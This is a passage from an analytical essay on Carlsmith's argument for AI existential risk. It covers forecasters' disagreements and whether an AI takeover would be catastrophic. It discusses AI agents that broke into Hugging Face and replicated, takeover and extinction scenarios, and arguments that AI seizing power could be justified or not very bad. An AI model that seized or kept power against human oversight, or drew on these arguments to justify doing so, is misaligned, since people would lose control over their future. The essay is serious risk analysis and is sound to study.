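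He also considered the catastrophe step largely a question of philosophy and ethics, so forecasting skill is less relevant to it. This is a good reason to give their 40% little weight, but it doesn't apply to their 5% for disempowerment, which affects the total much more. Replacing Carlsmith's 95% with 40% lowers his total by a factor of about 2.4, while replacing his 40% with 5% lowers it by a factor of 8.

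Carlsmith acknowledges the case for moving further toward the superforecasters' numbers. If numbers higher than his would have made him more worried, then to be consistent, lower ones should make him at least a little less worried. He also accepts that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining their reasoning in writing, in which case their low numbers could contain information that their arguments don't.

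The superforecasters gave a higher figure for a broader question. Assuming artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it will destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Their 1% estimate was for Carlsmith's six premises with a deadline of 2070, so the extra 130 years could explain part of the difference.

### What divides the two camps

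In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read background material, debated online and looked for "cruxes", or questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

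The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said that the project's arguments had not changed their forecasts. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so these figures don't estimate what experts in general believe. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

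The two groups agreed about some things that outsiders might expect to divide them. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. They differed on four other matters:

- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
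- whether killing every human would remain difficult for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

Society's response bears most directly on Carlsmith's fifth premise. The difficulty of killing everyone matters less, though a sceptic who thinks of takeover as extinction might give that premise a lower probability for both reasons.

Timing explains much of the disagreement between the two groups. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the probability of a wider range of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and major falls in population, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Some sceptics who would give a very low probability of disempowerment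 by 2070 may therefore consider it a serious possibility later. But those severe outcomes are broader than disempowerment, so the similar medians don't show that the groups would agree about Carlsmith's fifth premise without its deadline.

One of the questions expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. It was expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. That is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could change people's minds by much more.

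The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. Anthropic's replication experiments and the attack on Hugging Face provided some in 2026, years after the reviewers and superforecasters gave their estimates. These are better evidence that AI can gain access and replicate than that people would permanently fail to stop it. They should therefore probably raise a sceptic's probability for the fourth premise more than for the fifth.

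Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from the two groups' different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often gone extinct after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

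A commenter on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues thinks another difference describes the camps better. The worried group's first point in describing its own position was that "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely". The commenter says the sceptics left this out when they summarised the worried group's view. The point is close to Lifland's idea of win conditions.

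## Whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe

Carlsmith's sixth premise is about how good the future would be after a takeover, so people who imagine the same takeover can disagree sharply about the premise, as the superforecasters did. Their answers depend as much on their ethics and their definition of "existential catastrophe" as on what they expect the AI systems to do.

### The best future or the expected one

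Ord deliberately leaves open how to measure the long-term potential that an existential catastrophe destroys. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Ord says we could measure it by the value of the best future still open to us, or by the value we could expect if we followed the best possible policy. The second measure accounts for how hard each future is to achieve.

The two measures can give opposite verdicts. Score the best future humanity could reach as 100%, and suppose that after a takeover there is a 20% chance that the AI systems' future is worth 80% and an 80% chance that it is worth 5%. The expected value is:

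0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

If potential means the best future still possible, the takeover has reduced it from 100% to 80%, which hardly seems drastic. But if it means the expected future, potential is now 20%, and the loss could be enormous.

A third way to judge the takeover in the example is by the future that actually follows. The AI systems' goals may already be settled, so that only one of the two futures can follow, although nobody knows which. Someone who judges the takeover this way would then give the catastrophe step a probability of 80%. Given the same forecast, someone who counts the fall in expected value as the catastrophe could be almost certain that the takeover is one, and someone who looks only at the best future still open could deny that it is.

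Expected values also shift whenever people change their minds. Carlsmith therefore thinks a definition based on expected value would need a fixed standard, such as what someone would believe after six months of thought.

Ord's broad use of "humanity" complicates every version, because AI systems that are moral agents would be part of the humanity whose potential is at stake. But their future wouldn't necessarily be good, since moral agents can waste a future, as humans might.

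### Carlsmith's case for the premise

Carlsmith expects a catastrophe mainly because nobody would have intended the loss of power. The lack of intention matters mainly because nobody would have chosen the systems' goals for the quality of the future they lead to. Unintended outcomes can still be good, since people also make valuable discoveries by accident.

The argument therefore also needs the claim, which Carlsmith leaves mostly implicit, that most goals a system might acquire by accident would produce a future of little value. This is plausible if a good future requires fairly specific things, such as minds that enjoy their lives, because a system that aims at something else will provide them only where they happen to be useful to it.

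Carlsmith also wants people to share power with AI systems only if they know what they are doing and why. He says we currently have very little idea how to tell which AI systems deserve moral concern. In a later interview on The Trajectory podcast, he describes a worthy successor to today's humanity as a civilisation that grows wiser, with AI as a tool that helps people think more clearly.

### Would intelligent systems converge on good values?

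One reason for optimism is that a sufficiently intelligent system might work out what is good and then pursue it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung finds some support for a link between intelligence and moral understanding. The philosopher Peter Railton, for example, uses evidence about psychopaths to suggest that people's moral learning and their other learning depend on each other. In a summary of the paper, Dung also repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the 20th century's great scientists supported Nazi Germany.

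Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't make a system care about it. A superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers and still want only to make paperclips. It could reconsider that goal but would have no reason to change it, because a change would probably mean fewer paperclips. This defends what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess, which wouldn't come to see that it ought to win if it were made more intelligent.

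People sometimes revise their deepest goals after thinking about them, and Dung offers two explanations for why AI systems might not. Perhaps humans' real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. Or perhaps AI systems are different because training can set their goals independently of their reasoning. The first seems weak to me, since people have starved themselves for causes they believed in. The second is more convincing. Developers can train game-playing systems to maximise almost any score very well, and some have learned to go round in circles forever because it earned them points.

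A more philosophical version of the optimistic argument has three premises: there are objective moral truths, we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism). Together they seem to imply that a superintelligence would act morally. In a 2020 survey, 65% of the philosophers who specialise in such questions accepted or leaned towards the first premise, and 41% the third.

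Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a "moral judgement". If a system says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, a strict internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that conclusion doesn't change the outcome.

These replies establish that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but not that bad goals are likely, which a probability as high as Carlsmith's 95% also requires. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and good goals could go together in practice even if one can exist without the other in principle. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks no matter which reward they used.

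Thorstad offers some evidence for the optimists. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can learn moral concepts from human writing, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could probably have explained why it is wrong to break into another company's servers, but they broke in anyway.

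AI systems might also treat people well because doing so serves the systems' own goals. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider this possibility and two others: that the systems have lasting benevolent dispositions, or that they value human welfare for its own sake. They think none of the three is likely to be enough unless people deliberately design the systems to be benevolent. Carlsmith adds that a system's reasons to cooperate depend on its power relative to everyone else's. People have already lost nearly all of their power by the time the sixth premise matters.

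### Conscious AI systems that live well

Even if the AI systems didn't share our values, their own lives might be worth a great deal. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* defends this possibility from the standpoint of total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most total welfare, whoever has it. Even a civilisation devoted to paperclips could be valuable if its members were conscious and enjoyed making them. Satisfying a person's desire for a luxury watch can make their life better, even though that desire isn't obviously nobler than a desire for paperclips.

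The post also argues that consciousness may be common among sophisticated minds. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it may not be rare. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and an AI system could process information in the same way a brain does.

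Paul Christiano is less optimistic. In a passage the post quotes, he says people who expect to be happy for their AI descendants are thinking of AI as something like a child, when it might be just as accurate to compare it to a company. We might then get an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and pursues some strange version of profit.

Christiano nevertheless takes the question seriously. He calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI's. When he forced himself to guess, he estimated that unaligned AI's own flourishing would make up for about 25% of the expected value people lose by building it. He thought further reflection could lower that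 figure to 0% or raise it above 90%. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on his argument, notes that he still considers aligned AI preferable.

The best reply to the optimists is that a civilisation produces much less of something as a by-product than on purpose. Suppose that resources devoted to creating good lives yield 50 units of welfare, while the same resources devoted to anything else yield 1 unit, from the conscious workers involved. An AI civilisation with no interest in welfare would then achieve only a fiftieth of what was possible. It would also have no reason to spare its workers pain if pain made them more productive.

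*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that most humans are not total utilitarians either. They would probably spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families, and many would rather preserve nature than fill it with happy minds. If good lives would be a by-product whether humans or unaligned AIs were in control, the two futures might be about equally valuable. The post concludes that the value of alignment is very uncertain on a total utilitarian view.

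But a fairly small number of altruists could make a large difference. With the same invented figures, if people devoted 10% of their resources to creating good lives, they would produce 5.9 units on average, nearly six times as much as the indifferent AI civilisation. A defender of the post would reply that AI systems trained on human writing might include some altruists too, but we have much better evidence that some humans care about the welfare of strangers than that the AI systems would.

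### Systems that are only slightly misaligned

Aschenbrenner is optimistic for a different reason: he expects the systems that people fail to stop to be only subtly misaligned. A future under those systems might then contain most of what we value, depending partly on how different values combine.

Suppose a good future has five ingredients, such as happiness, freedom and knowledge, and an AI system provides four of them perfectly but leaves out the fifth. If the ingredients matter equally and their values add up, this future is worth 80% of the best one. If each ingredient is worthless without the others, it is worth nothing. Its value is probably somewhere in between and depends on what is missing, since a world without art would be poorer, but a world without conscious beings might have no value even if its machines stored a great deal of knowledge.

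Slight misalignment is also less likely given that the systems took power. Thorstad points out that a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would have little reason to overthrow anyone. If 90% of misaligned systems are like this and 10% have terrible goals, but the first kind takes power 1% of the time and the second 30% of the time, then about 77% of the systems that take power will have terrible goals. These numbers are invented, but under almost any plausible figures, terrible goals would be more common among systems that take power than among misaligned systems overall. Aschenbrenner's view is more plausible if people lose power through many small, uncorrected gains by AI systems, since no system would then have to be willing to overthrow humanity.

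### Power that people ought to have shared

AI systems might have a right to some of the power they took. If people had wronged them for decades, a takeover might look more like a justified rebellion than a theft. Carlsmith accepts that sufficiently sophisticated systems may have just claims to political rights and autonomy, and that people could seriously harm such systems in how they use, confine and train them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if we create systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to align them without mistreating them.

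However, AI systems could have a claim to some power without having a claim to all of it. If 8 billion people shared a democracy with 92 billion AI systems, people would have 8% of the votes. They might lose most of the arguments, but they could form alliances and would have a recognised right to object. Carlsmith's fifth premise describes a world where nearly everyone has permanently lost even that much power. If it was wrong for humans to exclude AI systems from decisions that affect those systems, it seems wrong for AI systems to do the same to humans.

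Carlsmith sees the possibility that AI systems have rights as a further reason to align them. Working with a system that wants to do what we ask may be ethically acceptable, even if forcing one to act against its wishes is not. He also warns that a system could be willing to seize power and harm people without being the kind of thing that can have rights.

### Compared with what?

If the AI systems' future has an expected value of 20%, as in the earlier example, the size of the loss depends on what people would have achieved if they had kept control.

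| Expected value under human control | Change if AI systems take over |
|---|---|
| 90% | Loss of 78% |
| 60% | Loss of 67% |
| 40% | Loss of 50% |
| 25% | Loss of 20% |
| 15% | Gain of 33% |

The first two rows describe a drastic loss by almost any standard. The fourth describes a serious loss, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it is drastic.

The figures in the top rows are open to doubt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that fully aligned AI would do whatever its operators wanted, including helping them rule everyone else, and that probably no human can be trusted with so much power. A future under human control could therefore be a permanent dictatorship. Even without a dictator, people might use their power carelessly or cruelly.

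But people who keep control can also change their minds. Assume that a future under human control is worth 60%, and that people will eventually learn whether the AI systems would build the 80% future or the 5% one. They can then hand over power if it is the first and keep it if it is the second:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60% = 64%

Even if human control were worth only 20%, the same as a takeover, the option to wait and choose would raise the expected value to 32%. This is a strong argument for Carlsmith's view that people should share power only once they understand what they are choosing. But the argument depends on people doing the research and being willing to act on it, and those who benefit from holding power may never want to give it up.

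The example also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. If there were a 10% chance that the AI systems would create a future as bad as the best one is good, and the chance of the future worth 5% correspondingly fell to 70%, the expected value would drop from 20% to 9.5%. Human control could also lead to terrible futures, so including them makes a takeover look worse only if AI systems are more likely than humans to create them.

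### Would AI rulers spare people?

People might survive a takeover even if the future lost most of its value. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die as a result, and the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. He counts it as death if the systems change someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent.

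He considers three main causes of extinction. The first is the takeover itself, because killing people could make it easier to win or to stay in power. The second is industrial expansion afterwards, if the systems boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. The third is that some systems might want people dead or changed, perhaps because humans featured heavily in their training, but he thinks this is unlikely. Industrial expansion adds the most to his extinction figure, about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for the takeover and 4 for systems that want to harm people.

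His main reason for hope is that the systems would give up very little by keeping people alive. They would probably have to delay their expansion by less than a month, and so lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A system that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss. Slight concern might not be enough if several systems were racing one another and couldn't coordinate, or if the system was in a great hurry. It also wouldn't protect people during the takeover, when sparing them could cause the takeover to fail.

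Greenblatt thinks it is about 85% likely that the systems would have some small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that such a motive wouldn't be enough. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive would keep people safe from industrial expansion. The motive could come from the systems' own preferences, or from trade, if aliens they met later would offer something in return for humanity's survival. The systems might also make an "acausal" trade, a bargain between parties that can't communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other will do.

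A commenter on the post accepts the structure of this argument but puts the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5% lowers the result from roughly 70% to 10%, so extinction would become much more likely than not unless the systems had no interest in rapid expansion. The commenter argues that if people were good enough at alignment to make the systems care about humans, there would have been no takeover. This is a good reason not to expect much concern, but it is less convincing against very slight concern, because a system could easily value human lives enough to give up a billionth of its resources for them and still want to rule. The commenter also worries that a system with a distorted concern for humans might keep only crude simulations of people that praise its work all day.

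*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. It presents these as possibilities that people can work to avoid, so its examples don't conflict with Greenblatt's 25%.

### Comfortable survival without control

Greenblatt expects the future to be much less good after a takeover even if nobody dies, because humans would keep only a tiny share of the resources. Whether such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe depends on what matters morally. The table applies four moral views to four outcomes.

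| Outcome | Total welfare | Welfare of people now alive | Survival of the human species | Human self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and the AI systems live well | Perhaps not a catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Everyone dies, and the AI systems feel nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| People live well without control, and so do the AI systems | Perhaps not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Probably a catastrophe |
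| People live well without control, and the AI systems feel nothing | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Probably a catastrophe |

Someone who counts only total welfare should care far more about what the AI systems do with the rest of the universe than about how they treat people on Earth. If humans keep a billionth of the resources, their happiness adds almost nothing to the total. Someone who cares only about people now alive should care mainly about how the AI systems treat those people. A takeover that ended poverty and disease would then be very good, even if the AI systems went on to use the rest of the galaxy for something worthless.

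Some philosophers also deny that creating happy people who would otherwise not exist makes the world better. Thorstad notes that this is one way to reject the catastrophe premise, since most of the supposed loss is the loss of future generations. Extinction would still be harmful on this view, because everyone alive at the time would die. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* treats those deaths as the main reason extinction would be bad, but argues that they wouldn't be far worse than the deaths from ageing that the same people already face over several decades. The paper also describes valuing humanity's survival beyond the lives of individual people as speciesist.

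For people who value autonomy, a comfortable life doesn't make up for losing control. Someone whose parents still made every decision for them at eighty would have missed something important, even if all the decisions were good. The same could be true of people living under AI rulers with excellent values. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, discuss whether AI that is reliably aligned with human values would end up policing them, and describe a trade-off between safety and autonomy.

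It is less clear that losing self-government alone would be a *drastic* loss. If self-government makes up 30% of the value of a future and welfare makes up the rest, a happy future without self-government still has 70% of that value. Losing it would be an existential catastrophe only if self-government matters more than everything else combined, or if other good things lose much of their value without it. Some people hold the second view because they think a life someone else has arranged for you isn't fully your own.
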